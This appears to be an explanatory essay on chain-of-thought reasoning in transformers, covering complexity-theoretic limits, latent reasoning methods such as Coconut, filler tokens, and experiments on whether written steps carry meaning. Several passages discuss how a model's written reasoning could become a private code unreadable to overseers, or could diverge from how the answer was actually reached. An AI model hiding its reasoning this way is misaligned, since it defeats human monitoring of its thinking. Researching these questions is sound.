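Each line depends only on the line above it and one swap, so each step is as simple in a series of a million swaps as in a series of four.

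Without writing, the task is easy only if there are few cups. With two cups, the model can count the swaps and check whether the total is odd. With five, counting isn't enough, because the order of the swaps matters. If the cups start as A B C D E, swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 5 gives B E C D A, but the same swaps in reverse order give E A C D B.

A network can process the swaps faster than one at a time by combining them in pairs, since any two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement. It then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one rearrangement is left, as in the addition of eight numbers. This takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. But the number of rounds grows with the number of swaps, so a network with a fixed number of layers can't use this method on a long enough series.

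A better method probably doesn't exist. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, rely on a theorem that David Barrington proved in 1986. It shows that tracking five or more objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems for circuits whose gates have at most two inputs and whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. A fixed-depth circuit for the cups would therefore yield one for every problem in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same. Most complexity theorists think they are different. (With four cups or fewer, fixed-depth circuits are enough.)

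### How power grows with the number of steps

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much more a transformer can compute with a given number of written steps. In the table, *n* is the length of the input, and the second row gives a tighter limit that Li, Liu and colleagues found later.

| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
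|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to *n* | Any task for a machine with a fixed number of states, including the cups, but nothing that needs much more than *n*² time |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A logarithmic number of steps adds little because it allows few different chains. If the input has 1,024 tokens and the model writes ten tokens from a vocabulary of two, there are 1,024 possible chains. A circuit can test all of them at once and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. If the model wrote 1,024 tokens, there would be 2¹⁰²⁴ possible chains, far too many to test.

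For the last two rows, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can imitate one step of a Turing machine with each token. To do this, the transformer must detect when two counts made at different places in the text are equal. This is difficult because attention computes averages, so a count of 3 appears as 3/10 at the tenth token and 3/20 at the twentieth. They pair each average with the average for a count of 1, which gives (0.3, 0.1) and (0.15, 0.05). The two pairs point in the same direction, so they match once the network rescales them to the same length.

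This construction needs some changes to a standard transformer. The transformer must spread attention evenly over the best-matching tokens, prevent tokens from attending to themselves, and be able to rescale part of a vector separately. The limits in the table hold with or without these changes. The last row also allows very long chains. For a 1,000-token question, *n*³ steps would mean writing a billion tokens.

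*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for circuits. With *T* written steps, a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of size *T* can solve, even if the transformer computes with a fixed number of digits. It does this by writing down the output of each gate in turn. For "(*x* AND *y*) OR (NOT *z*)", with all three inputs equal to 1, the model writes 1 for the AND gate, 0 for the NOT gate and 1 for the OR gate. The theorem allows a different network for each input length, with vectors that grow slowly as the input gets longer, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses one network for all lengths.

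Li and colleagues also trained transformers to combine permutations, square numbers repeatedly and evaluate circuits. Networks that wrote out their steps needed only a few layers, while the others needed a great many or failed altogether.

### Problems that need long chains

Other proofs, which rely on no unproved conjecture, set a minimum length for the chain. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied transformers in which each attention head reads only the best-matching token. They proved that such a transformer needs a chain at least proportional to the length of the input to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. This problem, called parity, is the cup problem with two cups. They proved the same bound for multiplying numbers, finding a median and deciding whether a path connects two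 points in a graph.

For parity, the proof fixes some input bits so that the attention heads attend to them. Each activation then depends on only a few of the remaining bits. If the chain is short, fixing a few more bits determines every token in it, including the answer, while many bits are still free. Flipping any one of those free bits changes the correct answer but not the chain's answer, so a short chain must sometimes be wrong.

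In an experiment with strings of up to 500 bits, ordinary transformers still succeeded when they wrote down only every second or third running result, but failed when they skipped many more.

Real models don't use this kind of attention, and parity and multiplication are both in TC⁰, so depth alone doesn't explain why models have trouble with them. Amiri and colleagues attribute the difficulty to training. Earlier work had shown that training rarely produces a network whose answer depends on every bit of a long input, and that such dependence is much easier to learn when the steps are written out. A chain of thought can therefore help even on a problem that a single forward pass could solve with the right weights.

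### Conjectures and assumptions

The claim that one pass cannot track the cups for every length assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. As of August 2026, nobody had proved this or even ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time.

Popular conjectures in this field sometimes fail. Самойлова's *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (2026) reported in October that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had independently refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. But Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof from Anthropic, published in November, that confirms the expected answer to an algebraic version of the P versus NP question. Neither result decides whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

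We don't need the conjecture if we assume that the network's numbers have a fixed number of digits, as they do in practice. Li and colleagues proved that such a transformer, if it answers immediately, can solve only problems in AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the MAJORITY gates. Tracking five cups is known to be outside AC⁰. But so is deciding which of two tokens is more common in a text, which models can do for any text of ordinary length. Because the limit appears only in extremely long texts, we can infer little from it about the texts people actually use.

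Under some assumptions, even unlimited writing doesn't help. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, studied an older design with fixed-precision numbers and no information about token positions. However much these networks write, whether they accept an input can depend only on how many times each token occurs in it, up to some maximum. They couldn't track the cups, because they would give the same answer if the same swaps came in a different order.

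### What training finds

Training still has to find the weights that these theorems describe. Huang and colleagues proved that gradient descent, the standard training method, can do this in one simple case, where a single-layer transformer learns from examples with written steps. One of their tasks amounts to tracking a ball under one of several moving cups. With five or more cups, this task is also as hard as any problem in NC¹.

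The network's ability to solve problems longer than its training examples depended on the task. On a task like turning a six-position dial, where exactly one turn leads from any position to any other, it learned from short problems to solve much longer ones. With the cups, many rearrangements move the ball from position 2 to position 4. This ambiguity made the network's attention less focused, and it could solve only problems a constant factor longer than those it had trained on. Huang and colleagues extended its range by training it repeatedly on its own solutions, and proved that each round doubled the length it could handle, up to the maximum their setup allowed.

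This is good evidence that training can produce a procedure that uses the written state, at least when the training examples show that state. The proof doesn't cover large models that learn from rewards for correct answers.

### How much a deep network can do without writing

The cups require unlimited depth only if the number of swaps is unlimited. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that combining the swaps in pairs takes 4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers for *n* swaps, where the brackets mean rounding up. Every four extra layers therefore double the number of swaps. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 swaps, and 80 layers are enough for 262,144. (The paper's own figures, 107 and about 440,000, leave out the rounding.)

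Trained networks came fairly close to this. Merrill and Sabharwal trained networks with 6 to 24 layers to combine permutations of five objects, and found the longest series that each could combine with at least 95% accuracy. Doubling that length took about 4.8 more layers. Their fitted line gives a limit of about 23 permutations for 6 layers and 310 for 24. Widening the vectors from 512 to 1,024 numbers added only about seven permutations. These networks had nothing else to learn, so a general-purpose model with the same number of layers would probably do worse.

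*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) finds that depth has grown slowly in open models. By its count, which differs slightly from Brown-Cohen and colleagues', no open model that reasons in writing has a depth above 17,000. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it. That would be a large change on a task like the cups, where going from 40 layers to 80 raises the number of swaps from 256 to 262,144.

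The gain would be much smaller on problems whose steps nobody knows how to combine in pairs. One example is computing the output of an arbitrary circuit, where each gate may need the output of the one before. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give another example, planning a series of actions whose results are uncertain. If the usual conjectures are right, even a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length is not enough for these problems, so they are the strongest case for needing written steps.

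### What the text has to carry

An 80-layer network could work out the final order after a dozen swaps before it writes the first line. Editing a line and checking whether the later lines change would show whether the network uses its written steps. When a problem needs more serial depth than one forward pass has, an ordinary model has to put some of the intermediate state into the text, though Coconut can carry it in vectors instead. Extra tokens alone are not enough, because Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC⁰ even with a polynomial number of meaningless filler tokens.

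The model doesn't have to write down every state, though. It could write the order of the cups after every thousandth swap and compute the intermediate orders in its activations. A reader would then see a correct but very incomplete record.

The state doesn't have to be written in ordinary words either. Five cups have 120 possible orders, and a model could use an unrelated word for each, such as "Tuesday" for B A C D E. The code would work for the model, but a reader without the key would learn nothing from it, as with the disguised Catalan numbers that Levy and colleagues imagined. In their measure, Sheffield and colleagues likewise count written tokens as a break in the hidden computation even if further training has made the chain of thought unreadable.

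## What rounding to a discrete token gains and loses

The voltages in a digital circuit are never exactly right. A wire that should carry 0 volts might carry 0.2, and if every component passed its errors on to the next, a long calculation would end in nonsense. Engineers prevent this by building logic gates that treat any low voltage as 0 and any high voltage as 1, and output a nearly exact voltage each time. Programmers can therefore work with 0s and 1s without thinking about voltages.

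Choosing a token is similar to this rounding. When the software picks "all" to follow "So long and thanks for", the next pass receives the word "all", but not its probability of 0.44 or the fact that "the" came a close second. If this rounding removes errors as a logic gate does, it would help explain how text could be a level of its own in Newell's sense, one that a person can describe without mentioning the network. But the discarded probabilities might have been useful.

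### Errors too small to change a token

*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) proves that, under greedy decoding, if the error at every step is too small to change the top-ranked token, the whole chain of thought is identical to the error-free one, however long it is. For example, suppose a model gives "282" a score of 9.0 and "292" a score of 4.4. An error that changes the scores to 8.7 and 4.9 still leaves "282" ahead, so the model writes "282" and the next pass gets the same token as it would have without the error.

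This is true almost by definition, since the theorem covers only errors that leave the choice unchanged. How often real errors are that small is an open question, and the answer depends on the gap between the two highest scores. If the top token has probability *p*, the gap is at least ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 4.6 when *p* is 0.99 and 0.4 when *p* is 0.6. If only two tokens are likely and random noise with a standard deviation of 1 shifts the gap, the noise changes the choice about twice in a million steps when *p* is 0.99 and about one time in three when *p* is 0.6.

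Rounding therefore protects the steps on which a model is confident. When an error changes the token, rounding makes the error worse by turning a slight disturbance into a wrong number, which later steps use like any other. Circuits have the same weakness, but their designers keep the two voltages far enough apart that it rarely matters. The theorem doesn't cover random sampling, which sometimes picks the second-ranked token even without noise.

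Even under greedy decoding, the protection is incomplete in practice. The proof assumes that each pass depends only on the tokens so far, but a model with a key-value cache also reads stored activations, where errors persist. In the earlier experiment with two number formats, replacing one version's cache with the other's often switched the model's choice of token.

### Errors that build up in vectors

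Coconut passes a vector from one step to the next without rounding it, so each step inherits the errors of the previous one and adds its own. Let *L* be the growth factor, the most by which a step can stretch the difference between two vectors. If each step adds independent random noise with an average squared size of *s*², Zou and colleagues give the expected squared error after *M* steps as

*s*² (*L*²ᴹ − 1) / (*L*² − 1)

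With a growth factor of 1.1, the squared error after ten steps is (1.1²⁰ − 1)/(1.1² − 1) ≈ 27 times that of a single step, so the error itself is typically about five times as large.

Zou and colleagues present the formula as exact, but they prove only that it is an upper bound on the error. In the example, the squared error could be anywhere from 1 to 27 times that of a single step. If steps shrink differences instead of stretching them, the error levels off. With a growth factor of 0.9, the squared error is at most 4.6 times the single-step figure after ten steps and never exceeds 5.3 times.

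A network could therefore control its errors without tokens by learning to pull nearby vectors together. Another proof in the same paper assumes that Coconut's vectors converge toward a point or stay within a bounded region, and the researchers' plots show them converging. A process that converges toward a point usually shrinks small errors too.

Zou and colleagues also tested the effect of noise on GPT-2, using 330 arithmetic problems and 300 logic problems. As they added more noise, the accuracy of written reasoning stayed level and then fell sharply, while Coconut's fell from the start. But in written reasoning they added the noise just before the model scored the possible tokens, where it could affect only the choice of token, whereas in Coconut they added it to the vector that the next step takes as input. A fairer test would also add noise to the stored activations that later tokens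 use.

No one adds such noise in normal use, either. Apart from rounding, Coconut's wrong answers come from what the network has learned, so a formula for random noise doesn't directly explain them.

### Why Coconut does better on one task and worse on another

The theory was meant to explain a pattern in Hao and colleagues' results. Written reasoning beat Coconut on school arithmetic but lost to it on a graph-search task, in which the model reads statements such as "Every dax is a wug" and has to find which of two categories an individual belongs to. Zou and colleagues reproduce the first three rows of this table but leave out the last three:

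| What GPT-2 learned from | School arithmetic | Graph search |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut's stages | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written steps, removed token by token | 30.0% | 98.2% |
| Coconut's stages, with identical "pause" tokens instead of vectors | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Coconut's stages, with nothing instead of vectors | 21.6% | 95.5% |

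Zou and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off between execution and exploration. A model that commits to one token at each step can calculate precisely but may follow the wrong path, while a model that reasons with vectors keeps several paths open but accumulates errors. They measure commitment by the probability of the top token, which they call the Symbolic Index. The index stays below 0.6 for Coconut in their plots, which show one example problem per task.

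The last three rows count against the part about exploration, because three methods that use no vectors also score above 95% on graph search. The gain over written reasoning must come mostly from training that gradually removes the reasoning steps. This agrees with Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' finding that a fine-tuned Coconut model hardly needs its vectors for this task. It also suggests why Zou and colleagues found that noise did less harm on graph search than on arithmetic. Disturbing vectors that a model doesn't use will do little harm on any task, which is a simpler explanation than their inference that search tolerates imprecision.

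Written reasoning also does much better on graph search with a larger model. In Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' experiments, it scored 85.3% with GPT-2 and 98.3% with a model of 1.7 billion parameters, while Coconut scored 99% and 100%. And a model can explore in writing by going back when it reaches a dead end.

The vectors do help on arithmetic, where Coconut scores 34.1%, well above the models that went through the same training stages without vectors. So the vectors contribute most on the task where Coconut scores lower than written reasoning.

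Later methods have closed much of the arithmetic gap. In *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) also used GPT-2, which scored 43.1% with written steps and 31.2% with a basic latent method trained in stages. They then trained the vectors so that a separate decoder could recover the written steps from them. Accuracy rose to 34.9% with one vector per step and 39.1% with two. When they used a vector for every token of the written steps, accuracy came close to that of written reasoning but did not exceed it. The modified version of Coconut mentioned earlier reached 41%.

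They also found that the written steps become harder to recover from the vectors as the latent chain gets longer, and that training with the decoder reduces this drift. Text used in training can therefore help keep the vectors accurate, even if the model never rounds them to tokens when it answers. But the vectors don't have to resemble word vectors. When the researchers pushed each vector toward the average of the word vectors in its step, accuracy fell to 23.2%.

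These arithmetic results all come from a very small, old model. They show that most of the benefit of intermediate steps doesn't require rounding at that size, but not whether the remaining gap would grow or disappear in a current model with much longer chains.

### Layer by layer or node by node

Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, compare the two kinds of reasoning without relying on noise. They represent a calculation as a graph in which each node computes a value from earlier nodes. Here is a small example with eight inputs, each 0 or 1:

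```
a   b     c   d     e   f     g   h     inputs
 AND       AND       AND       AND      layer 1
      OR                  OR            layer 2
                OR                      layer 3
```

If the inputs are 1 0, 1 1, 0 1 and 0 0, the AND nodes give 0, 1, 0 and 0. The next two nodes give 1 and 0, and the last gives 1. A written chain records these results one node at a time, in seven steps. Latent reasoning can take three steps, because a single vector can hold the results of a whole layer.

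In general, the number of written steps grows with the number of nodes, while the number of latent steps grows with the number of layers. The latent model saves steps, but in Xu and Sato's proof it has to be larger for a larger graph. The written model can compute one node at a time and look up earlier results in the text.

Xu and Sato use this difference to prove a strict advantage for latent reasoning when the number of steps is small. If the input has length *n* and the number of steps grows as (log *n*)ᵏ, latent reasoning can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, which is like TC⁰ except that the depth of the circuits may grow as (log *n*)ᵏ. Written reasoning with as many steps can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹, because a run of about log *n* written tokens adds no significant depth. Merrill and Sabharwal's result for short chains holds for the same reason. For an input of length 1,024, log₂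 *n* is 10, so 100 written tokens add only about as much depth as 10 latent steps.

The advantage is strict only if TCᵏ⁻¹ and TCᵏ are different, which nobody has proved. It also disappears for yes-or-no problems if the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of *n*, as a long chain of thought allows.

Xu and Sato's experiments used looped models because they were easier to train than Coconut. On arithmetic expressions, a looped model was 99.4% accurate after four loops, while a written chain of 64 steps reached 82.5%. On finding the fewest edits that turn one string into another, 64 written steps reached 94.8% and eight loops reached 90.7%. Comparing the number of steps exaggerates how much computation looping saves, because each loop reprocesses the whole input, while a written step computes only one new token.

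### Random choices

The same graph can illustrate an advantage of written reasoning. Suppose we want to know how many of the 256 possible inputs make the last node 1. Each AND node gives 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so the last node is 0 for 3⁴ = 81 inputs and 1 for the other 175. This calculation is easy only because no two AND nodes share an input. Nobody knows an efficient way to count exactly in large graphs where AND nodes share inputs.

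A model can still get an estimate from random sampling, by repeatedly writing down a random input and working out the result. In this example, an estimate from 100 samples would typically be off by about 12. If very few inputs give 1, simple sampling fails, but a more careful random method still works for graphs of this form.

Xu and Sato prove that written reasoning can carry out random methods of approximate counting and that latent reasoning cannot always match them. Their proof assumes that some counting problems have an efficient random method of approximation but no efficient deterministic one. But many complexity theorists have long suspected that a deterministic method can always replace a random one without being much slower. If they are right, written reasoning loses this advantage.

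The advantage comes from randomness, not discreteness. Xu and Sato define latent steps as deterministic, but others do not. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) treats a latent thought as a sample from a probability distribution, and Zhou and colleagues' method adds noise to soft tokens. But greedy decoding produces a written chain without any random choices. Tokens do have the practical benefit of recording each choice, so the inputs the model tried are available to later steps and to human readers.

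### Reasoning in tokens that are not words

Ordinary written reasoning is both discrete and in words, so comparing it with Coconut can't show which property matters. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) separate the two in *Thinking Without Words*. They added 64 new tokens with no meaning to a model's vocabulary and trained the model to write sequences of up to 128 of them before its response.

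The training has two parts. The first consists of three rounds, each with two phases:

1. The model reads a question, a worked solution in words, a series of new tokens and the answer. It learns to predict the answer while a mask prevents the answer from drawing on the worked solution directly. Anything useful in the solution has to pass through the activations at the new tokens. In the first round, the new tokens are random.
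2. The worked solution is gone. The model writes a series of new tokens from the question alone and learns to produce the right answer after them.

The second part is reinforcement learning, in which another language model scores the responses.

On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B scored 90.8% with the new tokens and 92.6% after similar training with written steps. The new tokens reduced the average output, including the response, from 1,671 tokens per problem to 144. The model did slightly better with the new tokens on general instructions and on questions that require combining several facts. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 94.6% on the mathematics problems with the new tokens and 95.0% with written steps.

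These results suggest that long explanations in ordinary words are often unnecessary once a model has learned from them. But the model's responses still contained ordinary words. For a triangle problem, it wrote its new tokens, then named Heron's formula and gave the intermediate value it needed. On a harder mathematics competition, its output averaged 3,438 tokens, of which at most 128 could be the new ones. Much of the reasoning may have taken place in the words that followed.

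The model's response depends on which new tokens it writes and where, which bears on whether the tokens designate anything. Shuffling them lowered the mathematics score from 90.6% to 82.8%, about what the model scored before this training. A larger vocabulary helped, up to 64 tokens. If the tokens only gave the network extra passes in which to compute, repeating one token many times should have worked as well.

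That is weaker than designation, which requires the response to depend on something the tokens stand for. Ramji and colleagues point out that a few tokens become very common and most stay rare, as with words in natural language, and suggest that the model reuses tokens for recurring concepts. But random typing also produces a few common "words" and many rare ones, so the pattern is weak evidence for that kind of reuse. The activations at the new tokens might also hold the important results, as the activations at punctuation marks did in Bai and colleagues' multiplication network.

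Editing the new tokens could provide better evidence, as in the test proposed earlier for Coconut's vectors. Suppose we replaced the tokens that go with one intermediate result with those that go with another. If the final answer changed to match, the tokens would designate numbers. Ramji and colleagues did not try this.

### An experiment to separate discreteness from language

To find out whether discreteness or language matters more, researchers could train four versions of the same model:

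| | Chooses one token | Feeds back a mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Ordinary written steps | Weighted average of word vectors |
| Invented tokens | One of the new tokens | Weighted average of the new tokens' vectors |

All four versions would need the same problems, number of steps, amount of training and source of randomness. The response would have to contain only the answer, so that no version could finish its reasoning in words.

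One task could be tracking the five cups through 10 to 10,000 swaps, where a single error usually makes the answer wrong and knowledge of the world doesn't help. If discreteness matters, the two versions that choose a token should stay accurate over much longer series of swaps than the two that use mixtures, whether or not the tokens are words. Rounding the mixture to a single token at every tenth step should then restore some of the lost accuracy. A second task could be solving everyday problems on subjects absent from the additional training. If language matters, the two versions that use words should do better on these problems, because they can draw on what the model learned from ordinary text.

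## Whether the meaning of the written steps does the work

In an ordinary program, the contents of a variable affect what the program does next. A chain of thought works the same way if the model writes 1692 because the lines above it contain 282 and 1410. But a model can write sensible steps and get its answer some other way, or benefit from steps that make no sense to a reader.

### The case against calling the steps thoughts

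The best-known sceptics are Subbarao Kambhampati and his group at Arizona State University. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) accept that models answer better when they write intermediate tokens first. They object to calling those tokens thoughts, because the name implies that the tokens resemble the steps in a person's reasoning and let a reader see how the model reached its answer.

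Their main reason is that developers usually reward a model only for a correct final answer, so nothing in training makes the steps lead to that answer. A model may write pages of loose prose even for an easy problem, and readers who read only parts of it find familiar phrases and assume the rest is sound. In one of the group's experiments, people who saw the steps or a summary of them were more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

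DeepSeek's R1 model wrote "aha" partway through a problem, and its developers presented the word as a sign of insight. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that a person's "aha" can mark a sudden change of mind, while the model's next forward pass differs from the last one only because the text is one token longer. They are right that the word need not correspond to anything that happened in the network. But every written step, including "282" in a multiplication, affects later ones by making the text longer. An "aha" might make the model more likely to try a new method because a new method often follows that word in human writing.

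They speculate that intermediate tokens are additions to the prompt. For many questions, some extra string may make a correct answer more likely, and training may teach the model to produce it. The string wouldn't have to make sense to anyone. They exempt tool calls from their criticism, because the program that runs a search command has to be able to interpret it. They also exempt research on how the tokens help the model.

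### Three questions about a token

The dispute runs together three questions about any token in the written steps:

- Causal influence: would the model have gone on differently if this token had been different?
- Designation: does what the model does next depend on the thing the token stands for?
- Shared meaning: does the token stand for the same thing for the model as for a reader?

If changing "282" to "292" in the multiplication of 47 by 36 alters the final answer at all, the token has causal influence, but the edit may only have confused the model. If the answer becomes 1702, the model has used the token as a number to add, which is good evidence of designation. It is also evidence of shared meaning, because a reader would get 1702 too. A private code, such as "Tuesday" for one order of the five cups, would have designation without shared meaning.

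Newell and Simon's definition of a symbol system requires designation, and therefore causal influence, but not shared meaning. Kambhampati and colleagues mostly argue against shared meaning, so the text could still be a symbol system even if they are right. However, some of their experiments also cast doubt on designation.

### Solving one maze after writing about another

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained networks of about 380 million parameters, starting from random weights, to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Before giving a path, most of the networks wrote out a search by A*, a standard pathfinding algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells that it has reached but not yet explored. It explores next the cell with the lowest total of two numbers, the steps taken from the start and an estimate of the steps left to the goal. If the start is at (1,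 3) and the goal at (2, 5), the written search might begin:

```
create 1 3 c0 c3
close  1 3 c0 c3
create 1 4 c1 c2
```

The last line adds the cell (1, 4) to the list. That cell is one step from the start and, ignoring walls, two from the goal. Because the format is exact, a program can replay the search and check every line. A trace counts as valid only if all its steps are legal and lead to the path the network gives as its answer.

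Some networks learned from correct traces and others from swapped ones, which paired each maze and its correct path with the search from an unrelated maze. The table shows how often each network found a legal path. Wilson and depth-first mazes have corridors without loops, while the other two kinds are more open and can have loops.

| Training mazes | Traces in training | Wilson | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer-style |
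|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Searchformer-style | Correct | 40.8% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Searchformer-style | Swapped | 45.8% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

The networks trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they usually did at least as well as the others, and on some unfamiliar mazes they did much better. Even the networks trained on correct traces sometimes reached a right answer after an invalid trace. On familiar mazes, 97.7% of the Wilson network's correct answers had valid traces, compared with 81.1% for the Searchformer-style network. When the researchers trained the Searchformer-style network further with rewards for correct paths, its accuracy on familiar mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct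 answers with valid traces fell to 43.4%.

Trace length was also a poor guide to problem difficulty. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a network trained on complicated mazes that failed on grids with no obstacles between start and goal, often after writing an extremely long search.

These results show that a network can benefit from written steps that are irrelevant to the problem, but not that a network trained on correct traces ignores what it writes. The two networks have different weights, and the one trained on correct traces may use the content of its steps even if the other doesn't. Researchers could test this by changing a line in a correct trace and seeing whether the network's path changes to match.

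A further experiment mixed correct and swapped traces in the training data. Swapping a small share of the traces lowered accuracy, but accuracy recovered as the share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the consistency of the traces matters more than their correctness. Another possible explanation is that a network trained mostly on correct traces learns to rely on them, so a few misleading ones lower its accuracy, while a network trained only on irrelevant traces learns to ignore their content.

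### Filler tokens

Irrelevant steps may help by letting the network do more computation before it answers. In 2024 Jacob Pfau and colleagues trained a small transformer to decide whether any three items in a list added up to zero. On longer lists, it did much better if it wrote a row of dots before its answer. A list of 12 items contains 220 groups of three, and the network can work on different groups at different dots. It learned to use the dots only with training designed for that purpose.

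Because the dots are always the same, a computer could process the whole row at once. But a dot can't carry a result from the network's last layer back to its first, as a chosen token can, so dots let the model do more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence.

The dots designate nothing, since they are the same whatever the list contains. Swapped maze traces might work in the same way. A network can find a route partly in parallel, by joining short routes into longer ones. But the traces contain varied tokens, so the network could also be using them as a private code. Giving it a different irrelevant trace for the same maze would help decide between these explanations. If its path stayed the same, the choice of tokens would have no causal influence, and the network would probably be benefiting from their number.

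### Arithmetic that irrelevant steps don't help

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, a team that includes Kambhampati, got a different result with word problems. A computer generates the problems, so a program can check which quantities each step should use. In one, the reader has to work out how many organs a salt marsh contains from the number of manatees in it and the organs in each manatee. The researchers trained small networks on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on longer ones:

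| Steps in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From an unrelated problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

On the longest problems, only the networks that wrote at least some relevant steps did much better than the roughly 15% a network would score by always answering zero. Steps from an unrelated problem were no better than none. The results may differ from those on the mazes because many of these calculations need the result of an earlier one, which makes them harder to do in parallel.

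The networks trained on scrambled text learned to begin with a jumble of names and numbers and then write readable steps. None of their traces passed the check, but much of each trace was still in order and could be useful. A trace can therefore be invalid as a whole even though some of its expressions guide later steps.

The same caution applies to the study's main finding. Even when the network trained only on correct steps answered 23-operation problems correctly, 31.6% of its traces were invalid, up from 0.5% for 15-operation problems. In just over half of these invalid traces, every line was readable and the arithmetic was right, but at least one step used the wrong quantity or named one that wasn't in the problem.

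In the manatee problem, for example, each marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. To count a manatee's organs, the network should start with the glands. If it starts with the manatees, it gets the same number, so the answer is right but the trace is invalid. The trace would mislead a reader about where the 21 came from, but the 21 would still determine the next line. Invalid steps of this kind count against shared meaning more than against designation.

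Puduppully and colleagues also tested whether the networks produce only the steps a question requires. The original problems always asked for the last quantity calculated. When the researchers asked for an earlier quantity, the network sometimes calculated the later ones too. For 20-operation problems, the share of correct answers that included unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. So steps that look purposeful may partly reflect how people posed the training questions.

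### Answers that settle early

If a model's answer is already fixed, its later steps may only justify it. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, tested this by interrupting models after every sentence of their reasoning and making them answer immediately. The 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B changed its answer during reasoning on only 32% of questions, and it wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change.

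These averages combine very different tasks. Ignoring changes that the model quickly reversed, the shares of questions for which Qwen3-4B's answer never changed were:

- 98.8% when it had to choose a tool
- 67.0% for multiple-choice questions
- 63.0% when it had to write a search query
- 23.5% for mathematics problems with numerical answers

So "decide early" is a good description of choosing a tool, but on mathematics the answer changed about three times out of four.

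Text written after the answer last changes can also be useful, because the model may be checking its work. A check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, just as an empty explanation would. But such checks seem to add little on average. When Datta and colleagues used a simple classifier on the model's activations to decide when to stop the reasoning, the model wrote about 500 fewer tokens per question and its accuracy fell by less than 2%.

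Forcing a model to answer partway through its reasoning doesn't always reveal the influence of a plan. Suppose a model writes "Let's convert the number to decimal first" and then needs twenty more sentences to do it. If the model is forced to answer right after the plan, it may give the same wrong answer as before, even if it needs the plan to reach the right answer.

### Replacing single sentences

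In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by letting the model finish. They used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten hard mathematics problems. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

1. They cut a solution off just before one sentence and let the model continue to a final answer 100 times.
2. They did the same with the sentence included.
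3. From the continuations without the original sentence, they kept those that began with a sentence of different meaning, as measured by a separate model.
4. They compared how often each final answer appeared with the original sentence and with the different ones.

One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 needs. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, and the model started toward 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. In a problem like this, a sentence that proposes checking the first digit could matter more than the one that multiplies 5 by 4, which the model would almost certainly write anyway.

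When the researchers forced the model to answer immediately, sentences that carried out calculations generally had the largest effect. When they let it finish, the most important sentences were usually those that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step.

They also blocked the network's attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the probabilities of later tokens changed. The two methods' estimates of which sentences influenced which were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average correlation was only 0.20.

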